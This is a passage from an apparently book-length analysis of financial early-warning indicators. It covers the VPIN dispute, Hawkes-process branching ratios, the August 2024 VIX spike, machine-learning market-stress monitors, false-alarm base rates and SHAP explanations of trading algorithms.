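Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara claimed in *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'* (2010) that VPIN had captured increasingly toxic trading in the hours and days before the crash. According to the version published in 2011, VPIN entered the top 10% of its historical range by 11:55 on 6 May and the top 5% by 1:08, and reached its highest level ever by 2:30, two minutes before the mutual fund company's sale began. They proposed a futures contract on VPIN that market makers could use to manage their risk, and suggested that regulators might slow or halt trading when VPIN was high. They had a financial interest in the method, having applied for a patent on it.

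A second case in VPIN's favour came in March 2011, during the Fukushima nuclear crisis. S&P futures lost about 2.5% in a quiet evening session after only 287,360 contracts had traded. VPIN had been in the top 3% of its range since 3 p.m. that day.

In *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Andersen and Bondarenko (2011) rebuilt the indicator from the exchange's transaction records for January 2008 to July 2010. Their curve for 6 May looked much like the original, rising from below 0.40 in early trading to 0.53 just before the crash. But VPIN had exceeded 0.53 on 26 earlier days, about once a month, and it reached its highest level only after the crash was over. With bulk classification, it had exceeded its pre-crash level on 49 earlier days.

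Part of the disagreement comes from what "the top 1%" means when there are 50 readings a day. Andersen and Bondarenko counted days instead of readings in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013). The bulk version of VPIN entered its top 1% on 3.1% of days, or about eight days a year. It entered its top 10% on about 16% of days, or about 40 days a year. VPIN's inventors had suggested that a regulator might halt trading at the 10% threshold.

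The more damaging criticism is that VPIN rises when trading gets busier, even if it doesn't get more one-sided. The early version assigned each minute's entire volume to either buyers or sellers. Suppose a coin toss decides which, and a bucket holds 40,000 contracts. If 4,000 contracts change hands per minute, a bucket contains ten coin tosses, which largely cancel out, and the average imbalance is 25% of the bucket. If 20,000 change hands per minute, a bucket contains only two tosses, and the average imbalance is 50%. VPIN doubles even though each minute is still equally likely to be assigned to buyers or sellers. Andersen and Bondarenko tested this with a random classification and concluded that trading intensity explained almost all of VPIN's systematic variation. When they replaced the minutes with blocks of equal volume, VPIN's correlation with volatility turned negative.

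Bulk classification has a related flaw, because it infers the imbalance from the size of price changes. Volatility is persistent, so a market that has moved a lot in the past hour will probably move a lot in the next one. An indicator made from recent price changes will therefore predict the size of later ones even if it contains no information about buyers and sellers. Andersen and Bondarenko tested whether VPIN improved a forecast that already used current volatility, and found that it didn't.

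Andersen and Bondarenko made the same point with a study from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in which researchers had searched 16,000 ways of setting up VPIN. With good settings, a reading in the top 1% preceded above-average volatility 93% of the time. Andersen and Bondarenko instead used recent volatility to predict S&P futures, without any tuning, and above-average volatility followed every reading in the top 5%. They admitted that the laboratory's markets may have been harder to predict, but 93% is much less impressive beside that benchmark.

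Easley and colleagues replied in *VPIN and the Flash Crash: A Comment* (2012) that their critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate". By then they preferred bulk classification to the tick rule. In the rejoinder published in 2014, they also argued that independent research had confirmed their results and, as Andersen and Bondarenko quote them, that VPIN had stayed in its top 1% for more than an hour before the crash. But by Andersen and Bondarenko's figures, the bulk version was at the 79th percentile an hour before the crash and the older version was at the 95th.

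Easley and colleagues had a better argument about classification. When they calculated VPIN trade by trade, it fell to unusually low levels just after the crash, while the market rose more than 4%. They doubted that buying and selling were balanced during such a rebound, and suspected that the tick rule was misclassifying individual trades.

So far, the tick rule has proved more accurate than bulk classification. Andersen and Bondarenko report that when Chakrabarty, Pascual and Shkilko checked both methods against the true direction of trades in hundreds of Nasdaq shares, bulk classification got 20.3% of trades wrong and the tick rule 9.2%. *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals*, Andersen and Bondarenko's later study of E-mini futures, also found bulk classification inferior. Its errors grow with volatility, so it exaggerates the imbalance most when a supervisor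 would most want to rely on it.

The evidence favours Andersen and Bondarenko on both the supposed record and the lack of extra predictive power, but they did not show that one-sided trading is harmless. In the Nasdaq comparison, VPIN identified over 90% of toxic episodes with the tick rule and only 64% to 70% with bulk classification. Andersen and Bondarenko also tried a signed version, in which purchases in one bucket offset sales in another; its value would be −0.20 in the example above. It was less noisy and seemed to pick up the momentum of trading around the crash, though they warned against adopting it without testing it against simple benchmarks.

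*How Much Screening Buys a Second* still described the dispute as open in October 2026. The *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) offers a new kind of test, because the prediction markets it covers run on a public blockchain that records who initiated each trade. VPIN calculated from the true directions strongly predicted how far a market's prices would be from the eventual outcome. The relationship was weaker with bulk classification, though still significant. This supports the critics on classification and the inventors on the value of the underlying idea, but the test concerned forecasting errors rather than crashes. VPIN readings also bunched near the maximum in thinly traded markets, where all the trades in a bucket may be on one side.

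*Hidden Order in Trades Predicts the Size of Price Moves* (2025) uses entropy, a measure of disorder, instead of imbalance. It covers 38.5 million trades in the exchange-traded fund SPY over 36 trading days in October and November 2025. The average five-minute price move was 0.081% when the flow of trades was most orderly and 0.038% when it was least orderly. Entropy did not predict the direction of moves, and bets based on it were right 45% of the time. A warning without a direction can still be useful to a supervisor, but 36 days is a short trial, and any such indicator adds information only if it predicts price moves better than recent volatility does.

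### Trades that trigger trades

Neither imbalance nor entropy measures what defines a feedback loop, which is that one event causes another. A Hawkes process, which seismologists use for earthquakes and their aftershocks, is an attempt to model this directly. In an ordinary Poisson process, events arrive at random at a steady average rate, and an event has no effect on later ones. In a Hawkes process, every event temporarily raises the rate:

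rate at time t = μ + sum of φ(t − tᵢ) over all past events i

Here μ is the rate of events that come from outside, such as reactions to news. (This is not the μ in PIN.) The kernel φ describes how much an event raises the rate and how quickly the effect fades. If a price change immediately adds 0.07 events per second to the rate, and the increase fades exponentially over about ten seconds, the change will trigger 0.07 × 10 = 0.7 further price changes on average.

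That number, the total area under the kernel, is the branching ratio. Its usual symbol is n, which from here on means the branching ratio and not VPIN's number of buckets. Each triggered event can trigger others, so an outside event starts a cluster with an average size of

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n), as long as n is below 1.

This is the sum behind the multiplier in the previous section, applied to the number of events instead of the size of a price fall. If six outside events arrive per minute and n is 0.7, each starts a cluster of 3.3 events on average. The market then has 20 price changes a minute, of which 14, or 70%, are reactions to earlier ones. If n rises to 0.95, the same six events lead to 120 price changes a minute. At the critical value, n = 1, the average cluster is infinitely large.

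### Rising, or always near the limit?

In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) fitted this model to 24 million changes in the E-mini's midpoint price between 1998 and 2010. They assumed an exponential kernel and estimated n separately in windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes. n was about 0.3 until mid-2000, reached 0.6 in 2002, and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. On this account, most price changes were at first responses to news, but later most were responses to earlier price changes, and the shift coincided with the growth of algorithmic trading. To check that n wasn't just another measure of activity, they kept each day's number of price changes but randomised their times within the day, and the high values disappeared.

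They also compared two bad days. On 27 April 2010, prices fell after a rating agency downgraded Greece and Portugal. The fall and the jump in trading volume were similar to those of 6 May, but n stayed in its normal range. On 6 May, n rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95 at the height of the crash, so the average cluster grew from under 4 events to 20. The contrast between a market reacting to news and one reacting to its own activity is impressive, but it is weaker as evidence for a warning system. By 2:30 on 6 May, n had passed the 95% mark of its usual range, but with a new estimate every five minutes, about four readings on an ordinary day would also pass it.

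Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, examined the same contract from 1998 to 2011 and found no rise in n, with estimates staying close to 1 throughout. They fitted the model over two-month periods and used a power-law kernel, which falls quickly at first but has a long tail, so a price change can have a small influence for hours or days. They chose this kernel because busy and quiet spells in markets are known to last a long time.

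The long tail matters because a 30-minute window misses influence that arrives later. Hardiman and colleagues estimated that the tail's exponent was about 0.15. This implies that about 68% of an event's influence falls within the following half hour if reactions start after one second, and about 84% if they start after a hundredth of a second. The total influence is the same, but when computers react sooner, more of it falls inside the window, so an estimate from short windows rises even though n has not changed.

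They confirmed this by simulating data in which n was always 1 and only the reaction time shortened, as it had in the real market. They then applied Filimonov and Sornette's method, with its exponential kernel and 30-minute windows. The estimates were below 1 and rose steadily from 1998, much like the published ones.

Filimonov and Sornette replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) that the long windows had a worse problem, because two months of trading include both calm and frantic days. If a model assumes a constant outside rate, it can fit the bunching of events on frantic days only by treating those events as having triggered each other. In one test, they joined stretches of pure Poisson data with different rates. No event had triggered any other, so the true n was 0, but the fitted value was close to 1.

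A simpler method makes it easy to reproduce the effect. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, estimate n without choosing a kernel. As the review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) explains, the variance of the number of events in a period equals the mean if the events are independent, and exceeds it if they come in clusters. Over long enough periods, the variance divided by the mean is 1/(1 − n)², and therefore

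n = 1 − √(mean / variance).

Suppose nothing ever triggers anything, but half of all days have 10 price changes a minute and the other half have 50.

| Length of counting period | Mean number of events | Variance | Estimated n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 | 430 | 0.74 |
| 10 minutes | 300 | 40,300 | 0.91 |
| 1 hour | 1,800 | 1,441,800 | 0.96 |

The correct answer is 0 in every row, and the error grows with the length of the period. Hardiman and colleagues corrected for the daily pattern, in which trading is busiest after the open and before the close. But a correction based on the average day can't remove the difference between calm and frantic days.

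Filimonov and Sornette listed further problems with power-law kernels. A few unusually long gaps between events push n up, and the exact shape that the researcher gives the kernel over the shortest delays can do the same. They concluded that their own results stood and those of Hardiman and colleagues did not, which seems too generous to themselves because they had not removed the error that the simulation exposed. Researchers who use short windows miss slow reactions, but if they lengthen the windows, they count changing conditions as reactions. They can't fully separate the two from the data, because a slow reaction to yesterday's trading and a lasting change in the news leave similar patterns of time stamps.

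Both sides agree that self-excitation over periods shorter than half an hour has increased, which matters more to a supervisor than the value of n. Hardiman and colleagues reserved judgement on whether n could warn of a flash crash. If they are right about the total, its level is useless as an alarm, because it has been at the limit for years and most days have passed without a crash. Only a change over short windows could be informative, and the evidence for using n that way comes mainly from the comparison between 27 April and 6 May.

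The branching ratio n is not the same as g either. Filimonov and Sornette's model treats price rises and falls as identical events, so n can be high in a market that bounces harmlessly between two prices. The model also treats the pieces of a split parent order as if they had triggered each other, although a single earlier decision caused them all.

### The VIX on 5 August 2024

The VIX, which financial journalists call the fear gauge, is much better known than VPIN or the branching ratio. The exchange operator Cboe calculates it from the prices of options on the S&P 500 to estimate how much the index is likely to move over the next month. Options work partly like insurance. A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, the strike, so a put with a strike far below the current index pays out only after a severe fall. Andersen and Bondarenko used the VIX as one of their benchmarks.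 Half an hour before the 2010 crash, the VIX relative to its average over the previous month was near its 99th percentile, while bulk VPIN was at about its 80th.

On Monday 5 August 2024, Japanese shares fell 12%. Before the US share market opened that morning, the VIX rose 180% to almost 66, its largest one-day jump ever. It had been that high only during the 2008 financial crisis and at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic in March 2020. By the end of the day it had fallen back below 39.

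*Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024* (Todorov and Vilkov, 2024), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, traced most of the jump to the way Cboe calculates the index. Cboe uses the midpoint between an option's bid and ask rather than the price at which it trades, so the VIX can rise without a single trade. Suppose a put has a bid of 5 cents and an ask of 15, so the midpoint is 10. If both rise by 5 cents, the midpoint rises to 15. If the bid rises to 10 but a nervous market maker raises the ask to 30, the midpoint rises to 20. The extra 5 cents reflect the market maker's reluctance to sell, but they raise the VIX as if investors expected a more volatile market.

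The effect is largest for puts with low strikes. Their bids are close to zero, so the spread has much more room to widen upwards than downwards. They also carry more weight, because the formula divides each option's price by the square of its strike. A put with a strike 20% below the index counts over one and a half times as much as an option with a strike at the index's current level. According to Todorov and Vilkov, puts with strikes below the index accounted for about 86% of the jump. The spread on some of them widened to more than 80% of the midpoint, compared with around 25% on other days, and the quantities on offer shrank. Trading volume in these options before the market opened was not unusually high.

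Todorov and Vilkov think that market makers were protecting themselves. They had sold large numbers of short-dated puts over the previous days, and at the close on 2 August they owed buyers protection on more than 300,000 contracts, covering about $160 billion of shares. They were reluctant to sell more in a thin market where nearly everyone wanted to buy. When regular trading began, other sellers arrived, spreads narrowed and the VIX fell within hours.

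Cboe disagreed. It acknowledged that thin trading before the opening had played a part, but thought that rising fear of contagion justified the jump, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street's Fear Gauge Spike Isn't That Surprising in Panicked Market* (2024). It defended its method again after the BIS bulletin appeared, as Global Trading reported in *CBOE hits back at BIS VIX criticisms*. *Pre-market trades blamed for record Vix surge*, a Risk.net report, points to traders who had bet on a calm market and rushed to close their positions. That is compatible with the BIS account, since a rush of buyers would make market makers raise their asks.

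Markets were under real stress that day. *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024* (2024), an earlier BIS bulletin, describes investors rushing to unwind trades financed with borrowed yen, which it put very roughly at ¥40 trillion, or $250 billion. Some increase in the VIX was therefore justified, and the widened quotes accurately reflected how hard it was to buy protection early in the morning in New York. It would have been a mistake, though, to read the shortage of option sellers as a forecast of 2008-style volatility in shares.

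Other prices at the time gave reason for doubt. VIX futures and the volatility implied by options with strikes near the stock index's current level, which were easier to trade, both rose much less than the VIX. The gap between the VIX and its nearest futures contract was the widest on record.

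## Machine-learning monitors and the cost of false alarms

Checking the VIX against VIX futures takes judgement, and a supervisor with dozens of indicators has to decide how much weight to give each one. Machine learning can choose the weights from past data. A program receives measurements from many past periods, labelled by whether trouble followed, and finds the combination of indicators that best separates the periods before trouble from the rest.

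### How a monitor learns

The developer chooses the inputs, such as volatility, trading volume or the spread. Market stress has no direct measure, so the developer must also define the event to predict, such as a fall of more than 5% within a month. Each training example pairs the inputs from one window of time with a yes or no for whether the event occurred in the next window.

Many monitors turn the inputs into a probability with a logistic regression:

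p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is a weighted sum of the inputs.

Suppose training produces z = −3 + 1.2a + 0.8b, where a is volatility and b is the share of stocks with large losses, both measured in standard deviations above their average. In an average month, a and b are 0 and the probability of stress is about 5%. If a and b are both 2, z is 1 and the probability is 73%.

A model can fit its training examples well by memorising patterns that occur there only by chance, so the developer has to test it on other data. Data from a later period make a fairer test than a random sample. A crisis lasts for weeks, and a random sample would put some of those weeks into training and the rest into the test, so the model would be predicting a crisis it had already trained on.

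### A stress index for US shares

Schmitt (2026), in *Algorithmic Monitoring*, follows these steps to build a Market Stress Probability Index for US shares. The index estimates the chance that the next month will be stressful from ten inputs, all monthly averages of daily figures. Four describe how returns vary across stocks: their standard deviation, their average size regardless of sign, their skewness (whether the extremes are mostly gains or losses) and their kurtosis (how common extremes are). Two give the share of stocks that rose or fell by at least 5% in a day. Three measure trading volume, and one is the number of stocks.

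A month counts as stressful if the market loses at least 5%, or if its volatility is in the top 10% of its history to date. Schmitt fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. The first fit used 120 months of data, and Schmitt then refitted the model every month on all the data so far to forecast the next month. Of the 239 months forecast between 2005 and 2024, 38 (15.9%) were stressful.

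The main benchmark was a logistic regression with only two inputs, the market's return and volatility in the latest month. VPIN had failed a similar comparison. Given a random month before stress and a random month before calm, the index gave the month before stress a higher score 80.0% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the benchmark. The index also had a lower Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for stress, 0 for calm). It scored 0.106 and the benchmark 0.116, while a constant forecast of 15.9% would have scored 0.134.

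These gains may be due to chance, since none of the index's advantages over the benchmark was statistically significant. Schmitt resampled the test period in 12-month blocks to see how much the results depended on particular years, and the 95% range for the first difference ran from −4.9 to +15.3 percentage points. Two more flexible methods, random forests and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees, did no better than the simple index on either measure.

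| Forecast probability of stress | Months | Average forecast | Months that preceded stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 37 | 3.2% | 1 (2.7%) |
| 5% to 10% | 83 | 7.4% | 6 (7.2%) |
| 10% to 20% | 64 | 13.9% | 10 (15.6%) |
| 20% to 40% | 28 | 27.7% | 7 (25.0%) |
| 40% or more | 27 | 70.3% | 14 (51.9%) |

The forecasts are accurate up to 40%, but they are much too high above that level, where a supervisor would be most likely to act. An alarm set at 40% would have gone off 27 times, 13 of them falsely, and would have missed 24 of the 38 stressful months. An alarm set at 20% would have caught 21 of those months, with 34 false alarms.

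Schmitt presents the index as a response to automated markets, in which feedback loops run too fast for people to diagnose. But the index can't detect these loops, because a flash crash that reverses before the close leaves little trace in daily returns, and it uses no order-book data. It is better suited to decisions that take weeks, such as how many staff to assign to monitoring or which firms to question about their borrowing.

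### Two forecasting projects at the BIS

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements built indicators of conditions in three US markets: Treasuries, foreign exchange, and the money markets where banks and funds borrow for short periods (Aldasoro, Hördahl and colleagues, 2025, *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning*). Each indicator combines measures of volatility, illiquidity and gaps between prices that arbitrage should keep close together. The currency indicator rose in 2015 and 2016 while the VIX, which is based on shares, stayed comparatively calm, so the indicator provides information that the VIX does not.

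The economists forecast how bad conditions might plausibly get, up to a year ahead. The 90th percentile, for example, is the level that conditions should exceed only one time in ten. To score a forecast of that level, they penalised it by 0.9 for every point by which conditions turned out worse than forecast and by 0.1 for every point by which they turned out better. Because underestimates are penalised nine times as heavily as overestimates, forecasting the true 90th percentile gives the lowest expected penalty.

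They compared a random forest with a simple model that used only the latest values of the three indicators. In forecasts of currency markets three months ahead, the random forest's loss at the 90th percentile was 27% lower. It also did better for money markets at horizons of two months or more. It was not significantly better for Treasuries.

A linear model with 44 additional predictors, including fund flows and central bank purchases, fitted past data better than the simple model at every horizon but forecast new data worse. This illustrates the danger of memorising past data. At twelve months, its loss for Treasuries was 18% higher than the simple model's. Each fit used 84 months of data, so the model had fewer than two observations for every weight it estimated.

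The economists also estimated how much each input contributed to the random forest's forecasts. In the BIS version of the paper, they stress funding conditions, overextended investors and the global financial cycle. The abstract of the CEPR version of *Predicting Financial Market Stress with Machine Learning* (2025) lists expectations about the economy and uncertainty about monetary policy first. The lists overlap, but a supervisor using them to decide which vulnerability to tackle first would choose differently depending on the version.

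*Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets* (Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) combines a forecast with a search for possible causes of what it forecasts. It starts from a price relationship that should almost always hold. If a euro costs 1.10 dollars and a dollar costs 150 yen, a euro should cost 165 yen. If it trades at 165.02, a trader can buy euros through the dollar, sell them directly for yen and keep the difference, so such gaps normally close within seconds. Lasting gaps suggest that arbitrageurs can't or won't trade.

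The researchers measured this gap every minute, calculated how much it varied each day, and trained a recurrent neural network to forecast the 20-day average of that figure 60 business days ahead. A recurrent network processes a series in order and carries a summary of earlier days forward. This one had more than a hundred daily inputs and gave each a weight that changed from day to day. The training data ran through the end of 2020, and the test data covered 2021 to 2024.

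The network's forecasts had significantly larger errors than those of a simple model based on past values of the gap, both over the whole test and on ten dates of known stress, such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. Aquilina and colleagues consider another test more informative, in which the network's forecasts accounted for 53% of the variation in the actual figures and adding the simple model's forecasts raised this only to 55%. The network therefore seems to have predicted when the gaps would grow, though it was wrong about their size. The researchers also claim that dysfunction is very likely to follow when the network predicts it, but they infer this from the smoothness of its forecasts, which is weaker evidence than a count of right and wrong alarms. The network also failed to predict the dysfunction at the onset of Covid-19, even though that period was in its training data.

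For the search, they gave Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1,000 news articles from early July 2023. They named four series that the network had flagged and asked for exactly three developments that a supervisor should watch. The first was diverging views of US monetary policy, which they linked to the turmoil in Treasuries that October. They chose this model because, by their account, its training data ended in early 2023, which is surprisingly early for a model released in 2025. If the training data included later texts, the model's answers may have drawn on reports of what happened after July.

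Even without that problem, one success is weak evidence, since a language model asked for three dangers will name three even in a quiet month. In a separate trial, the researchers gave a language model news from the two business days before 5 August 2024. The model named the risk that a stronger yen would force investors out of trades financed with borrowed yen, which happened. It also named Treasury trades and British interest rates. The researchers call this trial an illustration, not a formal test. Testing whether such a search helps would require running it on many ordinary weeks and counting how often it leads staff to investigate false alarms.

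A warning may be more useful if it combines news of a possible trigger with a measure of how fragile the system already is. Cyprus Mail's *AI could strengthen financial stability monitoring* (2026) reports that an indicator called SPOT improved models of the risk to euro-area growth, and improved them more when researchers added measures of existing financial vulnerabilities. This fits the multiplier, in which the same shock does far more damage when g is high, although SPOT was tested on economic growth, not trading.

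### Scoring suspicious trading without an answer key

Developers can check a price forecast against later prices, but they may never find out whether a strange week in a share was caused by manipulation. *AIMM-X* (Neela, 2026) describes a monitor for this problem that uses only public data and shows how it arrives at each score. Neela tried it on 24 US shares and funds in 2024.

For each day, AIMM-X measures how far a security's return, its volatility and the public attention it receives are from their averages over the previous 20 trading days, in standard deviations. It adds the three numbers, ignoring the sign of the return. A suspicious window opens when the sum exceeds 3 and continues while it stays above 2, with some tolerance for short gaps. If the three measures were independent and bell-shaped, their sum would exceed 3 on about one ordinary day in 13, whereas a single bell-shaped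 measure is more than three standard deviations from its average only about three times in a thousand. AIMM-X found 233 windows, or roughly ten per security in a year.

It then ranks the windows by adding up six factors, such as the size of the price shock and the rise in attention, so an analyst can see what produced each score. This makes a serious fault easy to find. The price shock is squared and on a much larger scale than the other factors, and it accounts for almost all of the highest scores. All of the top 15 windows begin on 10 January, the third trading day in the data, when there was little history for calculating a normal range. If the first few values are close together, their standard deviation is tiny and an ordinary move looks enormous. Meta scored over 7 million for a window in which its shares moved about 5%. Neela mentions the problem with early data but also suggests that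 the cluster reflects real volatility around inflation figures, and concludes that manipulation of Meta was unlikely.

Neela generated artificial attention data with realistic spikes to stand in for activity on Reddit, Wikipedia and other sites, so the surge of Reddit posts mentioned in the case studies is not evidence of what people did there. Neela admits that "ground truth labels remain scarce", gives no accuracy figures and describes the results as leads for human investigators. A proposed next step is to check whether the monitor gives high scores to cases that regulators have punished. That would be useful, but it would test the monitor only on manipulators who had already been caught. So far AIMM-X has shown that a transparent score is easier to criticise, which is an advantage, but it has not shown that the score can identify manipulation.

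### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the events it looks for are rare. A US share-trading session lasts 390 minutes, so a year of 250 sessions has 97,500 trading minutes. Suppose a serious disruption begins in ten of those minutes, and a monitor catches nine of the ten but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the remaining minutes. It would raise 9 true alarms and about 975 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be true.

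| Quiet minutes with a false alarm | False alarms a year | True alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 975 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 97 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 48% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 9 | 90% |

Catching the tenth event would raise the share of true alarms only from 0.9% to 1.0%, because the 10 true alarms would still come with 975 false ones. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure either, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.99% of minutes, compared with 99% for the detector in the first row.

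This also explains why Schmitt's index appears to perform well. With the alarm threshold set at 40%, it catches 37% of stressful months and raises false alarms in 6.5% of calm ones. About half of its alarms are true because, by Schmitt's definition, roughly one month in six is stressful. A minute-by-minute detector with the same two rates would raise about 6,300 false alarms a year and fewer than four true ones.

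The calculation treats every minute as a separate alarm, but false alarms come in clusters because a volatile afternoon can set a detector off repeatedly. If the 975 false alarms came in runs of 15 minutes, staff would face 65 false episodes a year, and about one episode in eight would be genuine. But a supervisor watches more than one instrument. For 500 shares monitored separately, the 1% error rate would produce nearly 2,000 false alarms a day.

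A detector with this many false alarms can be good enough to prompt a closer look but far too unreliable to halt trading. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each of the 984 alarms, the work takes about 164 hours a year. That is a reasonable amount of work for finding nine disruptions early, provided the analyst stays attentive through the false alarms. If each alarm halts trading, the average benefit of a true alarm must be at least 108 times the average harm of a false one for the halts to be worthwhile.

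A second check can help a great deal. If another detector with the same error rates examines every alarm, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, about 8 true and 10 false alarms remain. But market indicators seldom make unrelated mistakes. VPIN, the branching ratio and most stress indices tend to rise in busy or volatile trading, so two of them may well be wrong in the same minute.

### Few examples and changing markets

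A developer can estimate the false-alarm rate in this calculation closely, because a year of data contains plenty of quiet minutes, but the detection rate has to be estimated from a handful of events. If a detector catches nine out of ten, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Gelos and Schrimpf, two BIS economists who summarised both BIS projects for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), name the scarcity of severe events and the different ways crises spread as basic obstacles. They add that older early-warning systems often had high false-alarm rates.

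Older data provides more examples, but from markets that worked differently. In the study by Aquilina and colleagues, the daily variation in the euro-yen gap was nearly 40% smaller on average in the test years than in the training years, which may be one reason the network predicted its size inaccurately. Aldasoro and colleagues used only the latest seven years for each forecast. This keeps the model up to date, but a window that ends in 2019 leaves out the 2008 crisis.

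Even the definition of an event can drift. Schmitt compares each month's volatility with that of all earlier months, so a major crisis raises the threshold, and a month that would have counted as stressful before the crisis may count as calm after it. Manipulators can also change their methods on purpose. Neela accepts that publishing a monitor's rules may help them avoid detection, but thinks outside scrutiny is worth the risk.

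### Warnings that move prices

If an authority announces that a crash has become more likely, some investors will sell. Neela warns that publicly labelling a share as manipulated can itself move its price, but gives no data on how often or how far. Publishing a warning would be most dangerous when the warning is correct, because the sales it prompts would do the most harm when g is high, which is also when a good monitor gives its warnings.

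A warning can also make a market safer. Funds that borrow less after hearing it will have less to sell later, and investors who expect a fall may keep cash ready to buy. These adjustments take time, so a warning months ahead seems more likely to help than one issued minutes before a possible crash, when traders can do little except sell or cancel bids. An authority could keep short-term alarms to itself and question firms privately, but those firms may guess the reason and sell.

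Publishing the warnings would also make the monitor harder to evaluate. A warning would count as a false alarm if it prevented a crash by leading investors to borrow less, but as a success if it caused a crash by setting off a rush to sell. Retraining the model on that record would make it more likely to repeat the harmful warnings and less likely to repeat the useful ones.

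## Explaining what a trading algorithm is doing

When an alarm is real, someone has to work out which algorithm is causing the trouble and what it is reacting to. The firm that runs the algorithm can examine its code, its inputs and every output, while outsiders must infer the strategy from its orders and trades.

A firm can fairly easily explain an algorithm that consists of written rules. For example, a programmer could read in the code that the mutual fund company's algorithm in 2010 sold 9% of the previous minute's volume. A machine-learning model may contain thousands of decision trees or millions of numerical weights, none of which means much on its own, so the firm needs another way to describe what the model does.

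### What EU rules expect

RTS 6, the EU's technical standards for firms that use trading algorithms, requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms operate and to stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details. Neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II specifically addresses AI, but ESMA concluded from this requirement in its 2026 briefing that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. ESMA also wants national supervisors to check whether firms cover AI in the annual self-assessment that RTS 6 requires.

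A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains fully responsible for it. ESMA expects the contract to give the firm access to data, test documents and records. A firm that builds a trading agent on a rented language model may struggle to get this access, because the developer may not let customers inspect the model's inner workings.

The briefing does not prescribe a method or define how much explanation is enough. A reasonable test is whether a compliance officer could roughly predict what the algorithm would do in a given situation, such as when most bids suddenly disappear.

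### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

Feature attribution divides a single forecast among the inputs that produced it, showing how much each one moved the forecast away from the model's average. SHAP, one of the most common methods, uses the Shapley value, which originated in game theory as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members.

Suppose a model has n inputs, and v(S) is its average output when only the inputs in the set S are known. The Shapley value of input i is

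φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The contribution of input i is the average change in the model's output when i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time. In an invented example, a model forecasts the next minute's price change in basis points from the order imbalance and the recent price trend.

| Inputs known | Average forecast |
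|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Order imbalance only | 4 |
| Recent trend only | 2 |
| Both | 10 |

If the imbalance comes first, it adds 4 and the trend then adds 6. If the trend comes first, it adds 2 and the imbalance then adds 8. The Shapley values are the averages, 6 for the imbalance and 4 for the trend, and they add up to the full forecast of 10. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) lists this property among the reasons SHAP appeals to economists and risk auditors.

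The number of input sets to evaluate grows from four with two inputs to more than a million with twenty. Fast methods exist for decision trees, but computing Shapley values is harder for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) therefore develops an approximation that can also adapt as the program's behaviour changes.

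*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes between explaining a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour, its outcomes and its predictions. For a trading agent, these explanations might cover why it sold, why the sale earned what it did, and why it expected to earn that much. The answers can differ, since volatility, for example, may have a large effect on the profit from a position but hardly any on the decision to open it.

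Correlated inputs make attributions unstable. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes how this happens in gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, the first tree picks one by a tiny margin. The remaining errors then slightly favour the same input, so later trees tend to pick it again. After retraining with a different random seed, the other input may receive the larger attribution, although the forecasts barely change.

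Caraker and colleagues average the attributions of many separately trained models. On a medical dataset, this raised their stability score for the rankings from 0.376 to 0.925. The average helps a researcher who wants to know which inputs matter in general, but in trading, only one of those models sends the orders. If that model's data feed for one input failed, an investigator needs to know whether the model relied on that input.

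Attributions also depend on the background data used to represent normal conditions. Suppose a model's forecast is twice the order imbalance, so an imbalance of −2 gives a forecast of −4. If the background is ordinary days, when the average imbalance is 0, the imbalance contributes −4. If it is the afternoon of a crash, the average imbalance might be −3 and the average forecast −6, so the same imbalance contributes +2. Both calculations are correct, but the imbalance appears as a reason to sell in the first and a reason to sell less in the second. In tests on time series, *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) found that explanations changed with the background data, most of all for a common general-purpose version of SHAP.

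*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) found that SHAP values for brain recordings could jump between neighbouring, almost identical moments, even with a fixed background. If the same happens with market data, staff could mistake noise in the explanation for a change in the algorithm's behaviour.

But some changes are real. *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (2026) cites work on property funds in which the most important inputs differed between the global financial crisis, the years of low interest rates and the Covid-19 pandemic. It also describes comparing past and current SHAP values to detect when a model starts using its inputs differently. This could warn a firm early that its previous explanation is out of date.

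### A worked case from cryptocurrency markets

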